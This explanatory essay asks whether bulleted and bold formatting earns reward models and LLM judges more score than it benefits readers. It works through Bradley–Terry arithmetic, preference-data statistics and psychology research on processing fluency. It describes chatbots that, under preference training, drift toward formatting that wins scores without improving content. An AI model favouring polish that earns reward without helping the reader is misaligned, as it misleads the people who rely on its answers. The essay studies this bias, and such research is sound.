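# Why list formatting and structure may earn unjustified reward from judges and reward models

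## How a list can raise the score of an answer

AI chatbots often answer in bulleted or numbered lists, with headings and bold type. They write this formatting in markdown, a set of plain-text symbols that a chat window displays as visible structure. Formatted answers also tend to win comparisons with plainer ones. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found that both people and the language model GPT-4 tended to prefer answers with lists and bold type, and they called this tendency format bias. Calling it a bias implies that the extra score is a mistake. Some of it may be, but a good list can also help a reader, so some of the extra score may be deserved.

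Suppose someone asks which gases make up dry air. One answer is a paragraph:

> Dry air is about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 0.9% argon. Most of what remains is carbon dioxide.

Another has the same facts under a heading:

> **What dry air contains**
>
> - Nitrogen: about 78%
> - Oxygen: about 21%
> - Argon: about 0.9%
> - The rest: mostly carbon dioxide

A grader who cares only about the facts should call the list and the paragraph a tie. Other graders could reasonably prefer the list because it helps a student find the argon figure, or the paragraph because it works better when a phone reads the answer aloud. But no fair grader should treat the bullets as a sign that the percentages are more accurate.

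### From one choice to a chatbot's habits

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how the training method of that name uses choices like this one to shape a chatbot. Developers start with a language model already trained to follow instructions. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater (a person who compares or scores AI answers) picks the better one. The record of that pick is a preference label. Developers use many of these labels to train a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Finally, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

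A preference label records which answer a rater chose, but not why. A rater who chose the list because it was easy to scan leaves the same label as one who chose it because the other answer got a figure wrong.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

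If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. This prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. Any feature that is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones can help with this, whether or not it made those answers good. If it didn't, researchers call it a shortcut.

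*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a collection of preference data behind several open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used list-style structure, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. A reward model with no other information about those pairs would fit them best by scoring the structured answer 0.64 higher, because σ(0.64) is about 0.655.

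Suppose a prose answer is better in content than a competing list by 0.4. On content alone, the prose should win with probability σ(0.4), about 60%. The bonus of 0.64 for form puts the list ahead by 0.24, so the model predicts that the list wins with probability σ(0.24), about 56%, up from 40%. Reinforcement learning works on the scores themselves, so the worse answer gets a score 0.24 higher than the better one every time the two come up, even though the change in win probability may look small.

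The example is simplified. In real pairs, the structured answer may also have been longer or more thorough, and a bonus of 0.64 would include the effects of those differences as well as any preference for bullets.

Lambert shows how chatbots from the open Tülu 3 family explained reinforcement learning from human feedback before and after preference training. Before, the answer was four paragraphs of plain prose. Afterwards, it had a numbered list of five items with bold labels, then a list of applications and a list of challenges. Lambert judges the information in the two answers to be similar. The developers used a method that learns directly from preference labels, without a separate reward model, so a preference for formatting can pass from the labels to the chatbot without one.

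An automated judge does a similar job to a reward model, but it is a general language model prompted with a question, two answers and instructions to say which answer is better. Bharadwaj and colleagues define a reward model as a function that takes a query and one response and returns a real number, and a judge as a function that takes a query and two responses and returns a choice. A reward model's preference for lists is in its trained weights, and changing it usually means retraining. With a judge, a developer can at least try rewording the prompt. The prompt that Lambert reproduces from MT-Bench, an early chat test, includes instructions to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names, but none about formatting.

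Judges produce many of the rankings on public leaderboards, and developers use them instead of people to label preferences. A judge's bias toward lists can therefore affect training through those labels, just as a human rater's would. Lambert reports that labels from models perform comparably to human labels in academic work, though the leading companies still treat their human labels as a competitive advantage.

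### When the extra score is unjustified

Chatbot Arena is a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, from the team behind the site, imagine two chatbots, one accurate but terse and the other less accurate but given to long answers in beautiful markdown. The team says that no single scale settles which is better. They still adjust their rankings for length and markdown, but concede that deciding what counts as a distorting factor is partly a matter of interpretation.

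Here, formatting earns unjustified reward to the extent that it raises an answer's score by more than it benefits the reader. The benefit might be finding a figure faster, understanding an argument better, or making fewer mistakes in a procedure. Technical work often defines the problem more broadly. *BiasReducer* (2026), a paper on correcting reward models, describes formatting bias as preference driven by presentation choices. By that description, a student who picks the list because it makes argon easier to find would be biased.

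The bonus is measured in points, but the benefit is measured in minutes or correct answers. One way to compare them is to imagine readers who have checked every fact and used both answers for their intended purpose. The benefit of the list is then the score difference that would account for how often those readers choose the list over the other answer. This is an idealisation, but it lets us separate three cases in the example above.

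In the simplest case, the list doesn't help the reader at all, so the whole 0.64 is unjustified and the prose answer should have won. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) gives an example close to this. Someone asks for the fastest way to become an electrician in the United States. The better answer is a few plain sentences: finish high school, complete an apprenticeship of four to five years, and pass the licensing exam. The worse answer is a numbered list with sub-points, and its suggestions include a degree in electrical engineering. The list organises advice the person didn't need, and the paper warns that a reward model that overvalues formatting might choose it anyway.

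Probably more often, the list helps the reader, but less than the score suggests. If the list is worth 0.3 to the reader, the prose answer is still better overall by 0.1, but the reward model scores the list answer higher. If the list is worth 0.5, the reward model ranks the two answers correctly, so the ranking doesn't show the error. The bonus is still too large by 0.14, and training pushes the chatbot towards lists harder than it should. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models typically rely on several correlated surface features, each of which carries some signal about quality. If lists are such a feature, part of the bonus is justified, and removing all of it would also be a mistake.

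In the remaining case, a format suits some tasks but earns reward in all of them. Suppose a list should add 1.0 to the score of assembly instructions and 0.28 to the score of an explanation of why a war began, and the two tasks are equally common. A reward model that adds 0.64 for a list in both tasks is right on average, but its bonus is 0.36 too high for each explanation and 0.36 too low for each set of instructions. An audit that looked only at averages would miss both errors.

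People's taste for formatting seems to vary by task. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Chatbot Arena. When the prompt asked for an explanation, an answer with one standard deviation more bold type than its rival had 26.7% higher odds of winning. For translations, the estimate was 11.8% lower odds, but the margin of error included no effect. Lists were clearly associated with winning in only one of nine kinds of task, again explanation. The details are uncertain because a simple keyword rule sorted the prompts into tasks, but a reward model that gave the same bonus for markdown on every task would match these votes poorly.

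### What a matched pair can prove

Measuring the bonus means finding out what the formatting adds by itself. Comparing the average score of formatted answers with that of plain ones will not do it, because the two groups differ in other ways. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give the example of a dataset in which the negative texts also happen to have more typos and sloppier formatting. A reward model that ignored sentiment completely would still appear to dislike negativity. What they want instead is the average treatment effect,

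E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))],

where R is the reward, X the prompt, and Y(1) and Y(0) are two versions of one answer that differ only in the feature under test. For formatting, two such versions make a matched pair. A grader's formatting preference is how far it chooses the formatted version more than half the time.

Good matched pairs are hard to make because researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite an answer, and the model tends to fix typos and grammar as well. Reber and colleagues address this by rewriting twice. To test a list, they would have the model turn a prose answer into a list and then turn that list back into prose. They would compare these two rewrites with each other, not with the original. Since the model rewrote both versions, the effects of its extra corrections should cancel. The proof that this works assumes that these side effects do not depend on the direction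 of the rewrite, and that they add to the score separately from the feature being tested.

Those assumptions may not hold for lists, because turning prose into bullets can change what it claims. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who use the double rewrite, give a sample pair about exercise. In the plain version, the benefits of exercise "include" better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood, while in the numbered version the benefits "are" those three. A careful grader could mark the list down for its content, because it implies that there are no other benefits.

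When two answers differ only in formatting, a grader that usually picks the list is not necessarily wrong. Zhang and colleagues built 200 pairs for each kind of formatting by removing it from real answers. They write that an unbiased reward model should choose the formatted version about 50% of the time, but that holds only if formatting has no value to anyone. Lambert gives two answers to a question about sleeping better. One is a single sentence, and the other sorts its advice into things to do tonight and daily habits. The answers also differ in content, but the sorting alone would plausibly help someone act on the advice.

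Bharadwaj and colleagues instead compare the reward model's choices with how often people choose the formatted version. If people chose the list in seven pairs out of ten, an ideal reward model would choose it about as often. This baseline is more sensible than 50%, but it assumes that people's judgement is sound. If raters overrate lists, a reward model that matches their choices perfectly will still pass the test.

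Some tests avoid the problem by making one answer worse. *RM-Bench*, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes it, has short, detailed-plain and detailed-markdown versions of both a better and a worse answer to each prompt. Its hard setting always gives the better answer the plainer style. A reward model that relies on style does well when style and correctness agree but poorly in this setting, and almost anyone would call it an error to choose an incorrect answer for its style. However, only one of the three hard comparisons varies markdown without also varying length. *BiasReducer* adds a test built from real votes, using pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times longer and had at least as much markdown, but the person preferred the other. This tests whether a reward model can match people's choices when they reject the longer answer, but not whether those choices were right.

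### Three explanations

One view is that raters mistake ease of reading for quality. A list takes less effort to read, and psychologists call the resulting feeling of ease processing fluency. A hurried rater takes that feeling as a sign of better content, so the error ends up in the label.

Another explanation is that structure helps readers, so the reward is deserved. Lambert defends a similar view, arguing that style is closely tied to the information itself and that people have been too quick to dismiss it as superficial.

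The third view is that training and automated judging create the preference for lists, or enlarge a small one. Discussing surface features in general, Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that standard training amplifies weak patterns in the data into preferences that people do not share.

These explanations could all be partly true, but they imply different answers to three factual questions. One is whether people prefer lists when the wording and length stay the same. They should if raters mistake ease of reading for quality or if structure really helps, but they could be nearly indifferent if training creates the preference. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that votes on natural answers cannot settle this, and that it takes an experiment that varies presentation while keeping content fixed. Even a clear preference for lists would not show whether people were fooled or helped. That requires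 testing whether people understand or remember more when they read lists.

Models may also favour lists more than people do. A reward model that has only copied its raters' preferences should favour lists about as much as they do, so a much stronger preference must have some other source.

The last question is whether the preference for lists comes from people's labels. If it does, the labels should favor lists, and balancing them should shrink the reward model's bonus for lists. If a reward model still gives lists a large bonus after training on balanced labels, or on labels that favor lists only very slightly, then much of the preference comes from the training process or the underlying language model.

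## The view that raters mistake ease of reading for quality

If raters mistake ease of reading for quality, four things have to be true:

1. Lists feel easier to read than the same content in prose.
2. People judge a text truer or better when it feels easy to read, whatever it says.
3. Raters in a hurry rely on that feeling instead of examining the content.
4. Their preference labels record the mistake, so a reward model can learn it.

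For decades, psychologists have studied how ease of reading affects judgement. But their best-known experiments used single sentences and school essays, so applying the results to a chatbot's bulleted answers is a large extrapolation.

### How a feeling of ease becomes a judgement

In *Processing Fluency in Education*, Reber and Greifeneder (2017) distinguish several kinds of processing fluency, or felt ease. Perceptual fluency comes from features such as a clear typeface or strong contrast between text and background. Conceptual fluency comes from meaning, for example when an explanation is coherent. Retrieval fluency is the ease of calling something to mind. Researchers measure fluency by asking people how hard a task felt or by timing them.

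Reber and Greifeneder describe a classic 1991 experiment in which people recalled either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively, then rated their own assertiveness. Those who recalled twelve rated themselves lower, even though they had more evidence of assertiveness. Twelve examples are hard to recall, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that they weren't very assertive.

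A list's layout can make an answer easier to read, which could lead a rater to overrate the content in several ways. Easy reading is mildly pleasant, and the rater may attribute that pleasure to the content. The rater may also infer that an answer that was easy to read is probably familiar, and therefore probably true. Or the rater may see no reason to slow down and check it.

Schwarz (2020) reviews the effects of ease on judgements such as risk, trust and beauty. In *Metacognitive Experiences in Consumer Judgment and Decision Making*, Schwarz argues that what people conclude from ease depends on their own theory of how minds work. So ease could even make some readers rate a list lower. For example, an economist who asks why inflation rose and gets five easy-to-read bullets might suspect that the answer left out the difficult part.

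Trusting ease is sometimes reasonable. In the *Peer Review File* (2026) of a meta-analysis on repeated claims, reviewers pointed out that ease goes along with coherence, agreement among people and fit with what the reader already knows. But people don't notice where the ease came from, and treat a readable font as if it were a coherent argument. A clear layout from a human expert may well reflect clear thinking, but a chatbot can put a wrong answer in bullets as readily as a right one, so its layout is weaker evidence of quality.

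People can also prefer an easier option that serves them worse. Reber and Greifeneder cite a 1978 study of postal workers learning to type. Those who trained for one hour a day learned best but liked the training least. Those who trained for four hours a day learned worst but liked it most, so a developer who had only the workers' ratings would have chosen the least effective schedule.

### Whether lists feel easier

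There is little direct evidence for this. Reber and Greifeneder suggest that chapter headings probably make a text easier to take in, because they prepare the reader for what follows. Bullets plausibly help too, by putting white space between points and showing how many there are.

But a list also tends to drop words such as "because" and "although" that connect one point to the next. Suppose an answer about a peasant revolt lists a failed harvest, high bread prices and a new tax. The bullets are easy to scan, but the reader has to work out that the bad harvest caused the high prices. The list raises perceptual fluency but lowers conceptual fluency, so the answer could feel easier or harder to read overall.

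Research on storytelling gives some reason to take that second effect seriously. *Narratives are Persuasive Because They are Easier to Understand*, by Bullock, Shulman and Huskey, reports a preregistered laboratory experiment in which 554 people received information about a risk either as a story or as plain facts. White noise made some of the recordings harder to follow. People processed the stories more easily than the facts, and easier processing made persuasion more likely.

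That result supports the idea that ease persuades, but it fits poorly with the idea that lists are easy. Bullock and colleagues give fact sheets as a common example of non-narrative text, and a bulleted answer looks much more like a fact sheet than a story. Still, the experiment didn't compare bullets with paragraphs. The messages were recordings, so they had no visual layout, and an ordinary prose answer isn't usually a story either.

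In the Compar:IA votes, explanation was the only task where lists were clearly associated with winning. This is also slightly puzzling if lists won because they were easy to read, since explanations depend heavily on the connections that lists leave out. But votes on natural answers can give only a hint.

### Whether ease makes a claim seem truer

Much of the argument goes back to an experiment that Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz reported in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999). They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", a mix of true and false. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stand out well against a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which stand out less. The students called a statement true more often when its colour was easy to see, even though colour had no bearing on whether it was true.

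The effect was small. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, put it at d = 0.13, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Repetition, which also makes a claim easier to process, has a larger effect, with d = 0.49 in a meta-analysis of 70 studies that Silva and colleagues cite. There is also much more research on repetition. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, gathered 366 effect sizes from 182 studies.

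These figures are easier to compare with votes after a conversion. Imagine two groups of scores, each following a bell curve with the same spread, whose averages differ by d. If you draw one score from each group at random, the one from the higher group wins with probability

Φ(d / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An effect of 0.13 gives the easier text a 54% chance of coming out ahead, and 0.49 gives it 64%. The 65.5% win rate of structured answers in the Skywork pairs would take a d of about 0.56. An effect the size of Reber and Schwarz's would therefore account for only about a quarter of the list's advantage. This is a rough comparison, because structure may not have been the only difference between the Skywork answers, and bullets may add more ease than a change of colour does.

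Other experiments on how easy a statement is to see or read give very different results. Silva and colleagues list one with no significant main effect, one with d = 0.51 and one with effects between 1.09 and 1.65. This spread suggests that the effect depends heavily on the set-up or that some of the estimates are unreliable.

Recent work makes the effect of colour look weaker. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) tried to reproduce a 2008 finding that sudden changes in contrast affect how true a statement seems. In their two online studies, people read high-contrast statements faster, so the colours did affect ease of reading. But neither the contrast nor the sudden changes affected judgements of truth. After combining their results with published studies, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had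 thought.

Raters often see two answers side by side, which may give ease more influence than it has in some of these experiments. The reviewers in the *Peer Review File* noted that repetition has a larger effect when people judge a mix of new and repeated claims than when every claim is a repeat. People seem to notice ease mainly by comparison, and a rater who sees a list next to a dense paragraph can make that comparison.

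People can also unlearn the link between ease and truth. In a 2007 experiment by Christian Unkelbach, people judged obvious statements such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher" and learned after each one whether they were right. The true statements always appeared in faint colours and the false ones in strong colours. They then judged difficult statements without feedback and were more likely to believe the faint ones. Silva and colleagues, who built on this experiment, found the reversal harder to produce when the ease came from repetition. If this carries over to AI answers, raters who have found mistakes in many polished lists could come to distrust polish.

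#### Ease from wording and from memory

Wording can also make a claim easier to process. "Deforestation is a more serious problem than plastic waste" means the same as "Plastic waste is a less serious problem than deforestation", but people tend to agree more with statements that use "more". In one earlier experiment, participants judged 42% of "more" statements true, compared with 30% of "less" statements.

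Skylark (2021), in *More is easier?*, ran nine experiments with 5,643 people to see how general the effect was and whether ease explained it. The effect appeared for several sets of statements about the environment, but not for every set. When people agreed more with the "more" versions, they also read them faster, and this partly accounted for the difference in agreement. When the wording did not affect agreement, it did not meaningfully affect reading time either. This is decent evidence that ease contributed to the effect, although Skylark thinks other mechanisms probably did too.

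People sometimes find a task harder without changing their judgement. *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026) describes two preregistered experiments, with 128 and 135 participants. The researchers chose six ambiguous news headlines, three real and three fake, and asked people to give either two or six reasons why each was true, or why it was false. Giving six reasons felt harder. If people had relied on that feeling, they should have found a headline more believable after giving two reasons in its favour than after giving six. In both experiments, the number of reasons had no reliable effect on credibility judgements.

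The side people argued for did have a large effect on their ratings. In the first experiment, those who gave reasons to believe the headlines rated them 4.92 out of 9 on average, compared with 3.65 for those who gave reasons to doubt them. How easily people came up with their reasons had no detectable effect in that experiment.

The design limits what we can conclude from the results. Even the "easy" task felt hard, with a median difficulty of 6.83 out of 9, compared with 8.00 for the hard one. The researchers chose the size of the first experiment to detect a medium effect, about half a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as Reber and Schwarz's. Thinking of reasons is also a different activity from reading bullets.

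### What graders and readers take from appearance

School grading is closer to rating AI answers, because the grader reads a whole text and scores it. In 1927 a researcher named James had teachers grade four average compositions, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later the teachers graded the same compositions with the handwriting switched. The neater copies scored nine points higher.

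Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011), in *It Is More Than Just the Message*, combined nine effects from experiments of this kind. On average, graders scored less legible copies 0.76 of a standard deviation lower. The penalty was 1.03 for essays by school pupils and 0.39 for essays by college students. By the conversion above, an effect of 0.76 means that the neater copy would score higher about 70% of the time, more often than structured answers won in Skywork. Reber and Greifeneder think fluency is probably the main cause. On their account, neat writing is easier to read, and graders take the good feeling this gives them as a sign of the essay's quality.

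I would be wrong to treat a paragraph as the equivalent of bad handwriting, though.

A grader who can't make out a word may miss what the writer meant, a problem that doesn't arise with legible prose in a chat window. Some of the studies also compared extremes, such as handwriting that scored 30 and 90 on a 100-point scale. Graham and colleagues classed only one of the nine studies as a true experiment, and it found a penalty of 0.38.

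The same meta-analysis includes a result that contradicts the ease account. Researchers typed up handwritten essays, keeping every error, and had graders score both versions. Typed text is easier to read, but graders scored it 0.48 standard deviations lower, and lower in all seven comparisons. In an earlier study, graders said they preferred to score handwriting even though it was harder to read. They sympathised with the writer, mentally filled in gaps, and expected typed work to be more polished.

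In that case, expectations seem to have mattered more than ease of reading. Lists could benefit from expectations too, since a rater may see headings and bullets as marks of a careful, professional document and reward the answer for that, even if it was no easier to read. The reward would still be unjustified if the answer only looked careful, but clearer prose wouldn't earn the same reward.

Graders may also reward presentation on purpose. *The effect of variations in handwriting and print on evaluation* is one of the few grading studies to touch on formatting. In it, 53 teachers graded compositions that experts had marked at 80%. The copies varied in legibility and writing tool, and some used colour or underlining. The teachers let features affect the grade if they thought them fair and relevant, and overlooked those they thought irrelevant. A rater who rewards good organisation because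 they think it is part of a good answer isn't mistaking ease of reading for quality.

#### Pages without content

To isolate the effect of appearance, Wobbrock, Hattatoglu and colleagues (2021), in *The Goldilocks zone*, built imitation news pages from "lorem ipsum", the Latin filler text that designers use, with blurred images and dead links. They asked 31 undergraduates to rate how believable each of 24 pages would seem if it had real content. In a second study, 30 other students rated real and fake news articles that scrolled past at 5,600 words a minute, about twenty times normal reading speed.

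Article length, the number and density of images, and the face and size of the font all affected how credible readers found a page. Students found pages that balanced these features the most credible, which suggests that more formatting may not always look better. But people in these studies had only appearance to judge by, so the results show that people can form an impression from appearance, but not how much that impression affects their judgment when they also have an argument to read.

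Sound quality has a similar effect, even when listeners can hear all the content. Eryn Newman and Norbert Schwarz played people conference talks and radio interviews with scientists, varying only the audio quality. Listeners thought less of both the research and the researcher when the audio was poor. However, plain prose usually isn't an obstacle in the way that bad audio and bad handwriting are.

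### Whether raters rely on the feeling

A rater could find a list easier to read and still judge the content on its merits. The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, is a standard account of when people do this. People who care about a question, and have the time and knowledge to think it through, mostly examine the arguments, which Petty and Cacioppo called the central route to persuasion. People who lack the motivation or the means take the peripheral route. Instead of examining the content, they use heuristics, quick rules based on surface cues such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert or how many points there are.

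Bullets make the number of points unusually easy to see. If the model applies to rating, formatting should matter least when the rater already knows the right answer and most when the rater can't judge the answer, as when someone with no medical training compares two accounts of a drug interaction.

Some evidence suggests that attention to accuracy weakens the effect of ease. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found that repetition did not make claims seem truer when people focused on accuracy. Raters told to check facts are in a somewhat similar position, if they follow that instruction.

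Researchers have also tried warning people, with mixed results:

- Graders showed less bias toward legible essays when it became obvious that ease might influence them, according to Reber and Greifeneder.
- Warnings reduced the extra credibility that repeated claims enjoy in experiments by Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*.
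- In two of the experiments on "more" and "less", Skylark told people not to go by how easily the sentences read. This had no meaningful effect.

If people treated ease only as information, they should be able to ignore it once they know it is misleading. Skylark's result suggests that they can't always do that, or that ease wasn't the main cause of the effect. Timing may also matter. The reviewers in the *Peer Review File* cite a 2020 study in which warnings about repeated claims worked if people got them when they first saw the claims, but not if they got them just before judging. A developer who wants annotators to disregard formatting should probably tell them before they read the answers.

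#### How annotators read

None of these experiments observed paid annotators comparing AI answers, so the claim that annotators skim rests mostly on inference, partly from reading speed. The figures from Wobbrock and colleagues imply that people normally read about 280 words a minute. At that speed, reading two 400-word answers once takes almost three minutes, before any checking. An annotator who submits a choice after one minute can't have read both in full at a normal pace.

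Graders have taken shortcuts for a long time. Graham and colleagues recount how, in 1929, a researcher named Sheppard imagined what a grader might do with a messy paper. The grader might give up partway and assign a low mark, glance at it and award whatever the student seemed to deserve, or read it all and still mark it down. Training doesn't necessarily remove the influence of presentation. In six of the seven comparisons of typed and handwritten essays, the graders had been trained to score, and they still marked the typed copies lower.

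Time pressure alone may not be enough to make people rely on ease. The second experiment in *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* gave some participants a 20-second limit, and the number of reasons still had no reliable effect on credibility.

Developers could use records of how long each comparison took to test whether skimming causes the preference for lists. If it does, the preference should be stronger among quick choices than among slow ones. Developers would have to account for pairs that are quick to judge because one answer is obviously better.

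### What the labels record

Not every rater has to make the mistake for it to show up in the labels. Suppose two answers are equally good, and a share q of raters always pick the list because it is easier to read, while everyone else chooses at random. The list then wins with probability

q + (1 − q)/2 = 0.5 + q/2.

q would have to be 0.31 to produce the 65.5% in the Skywork data. A reward model trained on the pooled labels would learn about the same bonus whether 31% of raters always chose by ease or every rater leaned slightly towards lists. A developer could drop the labels of careless raters, which would help in the first case but do little in the second.

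The most direct attempt to find such a lean in real labels comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, whose main aim was to explain why chatbots give such similar answers after preference training. They propose that raters favour familiar, predictable text, and cite research on processing fluency as one reason. In their model, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

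r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε.

Here r_true is the answer's true quality and ε is random noise. The term π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a base model, a language model without preference training, would produce that answer. Its logarithm measures typicality, or how predictable the text is. The weight α is how much reward typicality adds when true quality stays the same. If α is zero, raters don't care how typical the text is.

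To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and treated correctness as the measure of true quality. In the Bradley–Terry model, equal terms for true quality cancel, which leaves

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α(ℓ_A − ℓ_B)),

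where ℓ is the log-probability of an answer. They computed this per token, a token being a word or part of one. This matters because the total log-probability falls as an answer gets longer, so without averaging, the measure would count long answers as untypical.

The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the base model GLM 4.5. Taken at face value, the lower estimate means that if one answer's tokens are on average 2.7 times as probable as another's (a difference of 1 in log-probability), people would rate the first answer more helpful about 64% of the time.

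This effect may not all be bias. Two answers can be equally correct and still differ in how complete, relevant or well written they are. A garbled sentence is both improbable and unhelpful, so part of α may reflect real quality that the correctness rating leaves out. But α could also understate the bias. If ease of reading raises the correctness ratings themselves, matching answers on those ratings hides part of the effect.

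Above all, α measures a preference for familiar text, not for lists. *Verbalized Sampling* offers evidence that human raters favour predictable text, which fits the idea that they reward ease, but it doesn't follow that a bulleted answer is more predictable than the same content in prose. Researchers could check by computing the log-probability of both versions in matched pairs and measuring how much of the formatting preference the difference explains. For typicality to account for the whole 0.64 bonus estimated from the Skywork pairs, the list's tokens would have to be about three times as probable as the prose's on average, which seems a large gap for two versions of one answer.

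## The view that structure helps readers and earns its reward

A rater who picks a list because it is easier to read may be right. If the layout shows how the parts of an answer relate, readers should find information faster, understand more and remember more. Any extra points a reward model gave lists would then be justified.

Psychologists and document designers were testing whether structure helps readers long before chatbots existed. They often measured what people could recall or answer after reading, regardless of which version they preferred. The results are encouraging for some kinds of text. But many of the experiments changed words such as "first" and "because" and left the layout alone, so they are better evidence for clear organisation than for bullets.

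### How structure could help

Janssen and Jansen (2018), in *Persuasion by numbers*, use the example of an insurer's letter refusing a travel claim. The insurer gives two reasons: the policy doesn't cover damage outside the EU, and the insurer ended the policy because the customer stopped paying the premium. The plainest version of the letter has the phrase "the following reasons" and then gives them one after another. The numbered version has "two reasons" instead and introduces them with "the first reason is" and "the second reason is".

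The numbers make the explanation easier to follow. A customer who reaches "the second reason" knows that the point about the EU is finished and that the last reason for the same decision is starting. Without the numbers, the customer might mistake the end of the policy for a third reason, when it is only a consequence of the missed payments. A bulleted list with a good introductory line could make this just as clear.

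Janssen and Jansen argue that readers who don't have to work out the structure have more attention left for the reasons, so numbering should help strong reasons and expose weak ones. If people instead mistake ease for quality, numbering should make weak and strong reasons alike seem better. In Janssen and Jansen's experiment with 265 people, letters with numbers in both places led readers to think more about the reasons, remember them better and find the refusals more persuasive.

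### What readers remember

Lorch and Chen (1986) ran the classic experiment on numbering, reported in *Effects of Number Signals on Reading and Recall*. They gave 120 college-age readers two texts, each with ten target sentences, and timed how long they spent on each target sentence. Half the readers saw numbers in front of those sentences. Afterwards, half the readers wrote down whatever they could remember, while the others were given cues.

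Numbers improved recall when people had no cues, and people's answers followed the order of the text more closely. With cues, the numbers made no difference. People who read the plain sentences had apparently stored them about as well, but had more trouble recalling them without cues. This suggests that numbering is most useful to someone who has to work from memory, such as a driver checking a car before a long trip, and may do little for someone whose surroundings supply the cues.

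The numbers also made people read the target sentences more slowly. Janssen and Jansen report that the better recall was attributed to this extra reading time. If so, careful readers could get the same benefit from plain sentences by slowing down. The numbers still help, because most people won't slow down unprompted, but reading takes longer. This fits poorly with the idea that numbered answers win because people take them in faster.

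There is some evidence on understanding as well as memory. Sanders, Land and Mulder (2007) added "first", "second" and "third" to texts, along with other changes, and tested people in a laboratory and in a more natural setting. Janssen and Jansen report that comprehension improved in this study too, but the improvement can't be attributed to the ordinals alone.

Headings resemble what psychologists call advance organisers, which people read before a text to get a framework for it. Corkill (1992), in *Advance organizers*, reviewed 30 experiments from the previous 14 years. Some found no benefit, but Corkill concluded overall that organisers help people recall what they read. Corkill built the review around summaries of the individual experiments, although Janssen and Jansen call it a meta-analysis.

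The organisers in Corkill's review were all paragraphs, so the review supports telling readers what is coming, which a chatbot can do without markdown. An answer about a lamp that won't turn on could begin, "Three things usually cause this, and the bulb is the easiest to check." That answer and a bulleted one are both well organised, so a rater should credit the bullets only for what they add beyond the opening sentence.

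#### Bullets against the same items in a paragraph

Researchers have also compared bulleted lists with the same items run together in a paragraph, in five experiments with health flyers, direct mail letters and recipes. In three, people remembered the content of the items better when they had bullets, although the advantage shrank when the items were of different kinds. In two, people remembered less of the text around a bulleted list. Bullets also improved readers' opinion of the text in two experiments.

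Bullets seem partly to shift readers' attention to the listed items from the text around them. Suppose an answer about a painkiller lists five side effects, then warns in a sentence below the list against taking it with alcohol. A reader who remembers one more side effect but forgets the warning is worse off. On a test covering only the bulleted items, though, the bullets would appear to have helped.

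People often consult an answer without reading it all, so memory is also the wrong measure for many answers. Someone who reads a 400-word answer from the top at 280 words a minute will take about 43 seconds on average to find one fact. If the answer has six sections with short headings, they can read the headings in about four seconds and find the fact in the right section in about seven more. People skim plain paragraphs too, so the real saving is probably smaller. Experiments on recall can't detect this saving, because everyone in them has to read the whole text.

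Instructions are another promising case. Morrow, Leirer and Altieri reported in 1995 that list formats improved medication instructions for older adults.

### What a list can lose

A list presents its points as parallel, which can hide how they are related. For example, a bulleted account of a peasant revolt can hide the link between the harvest and the price of bread. A list can also hide that one point limits another, or that a point matters only if something else is true.

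Readers seem to remember causal connections better than parallel ones. Sanders and Noordman (2000), in *The Role of Coherence Relations and Their Linguistic Markers in Text Processing*, compared text whose parts formed a problem and its solution with text whose parts formed a list. People recalled the problem-and-solution text better and did better at judging statements about it. Phrases that announced the connection in advance, such as "a solution is in sight now", sped up reading but did not affect recall. So the connection between the ideas itself helped memory, and a writer who breaks an explanation into separate points may lose that benefit even if the writer keeps every fact.

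Connecting words such as "because" and "but" can also help readers understand a text, though not consistently. Researchers added and removed connecting words in 20 Dutch texts and tested 794 secondary-school students. Words that marked causes and contrasts improved understanding, while words that only added one point to another made it worse. The effects were mostly limited to nearby sentences, and understanding of the whole text improved only when the text was difficult.

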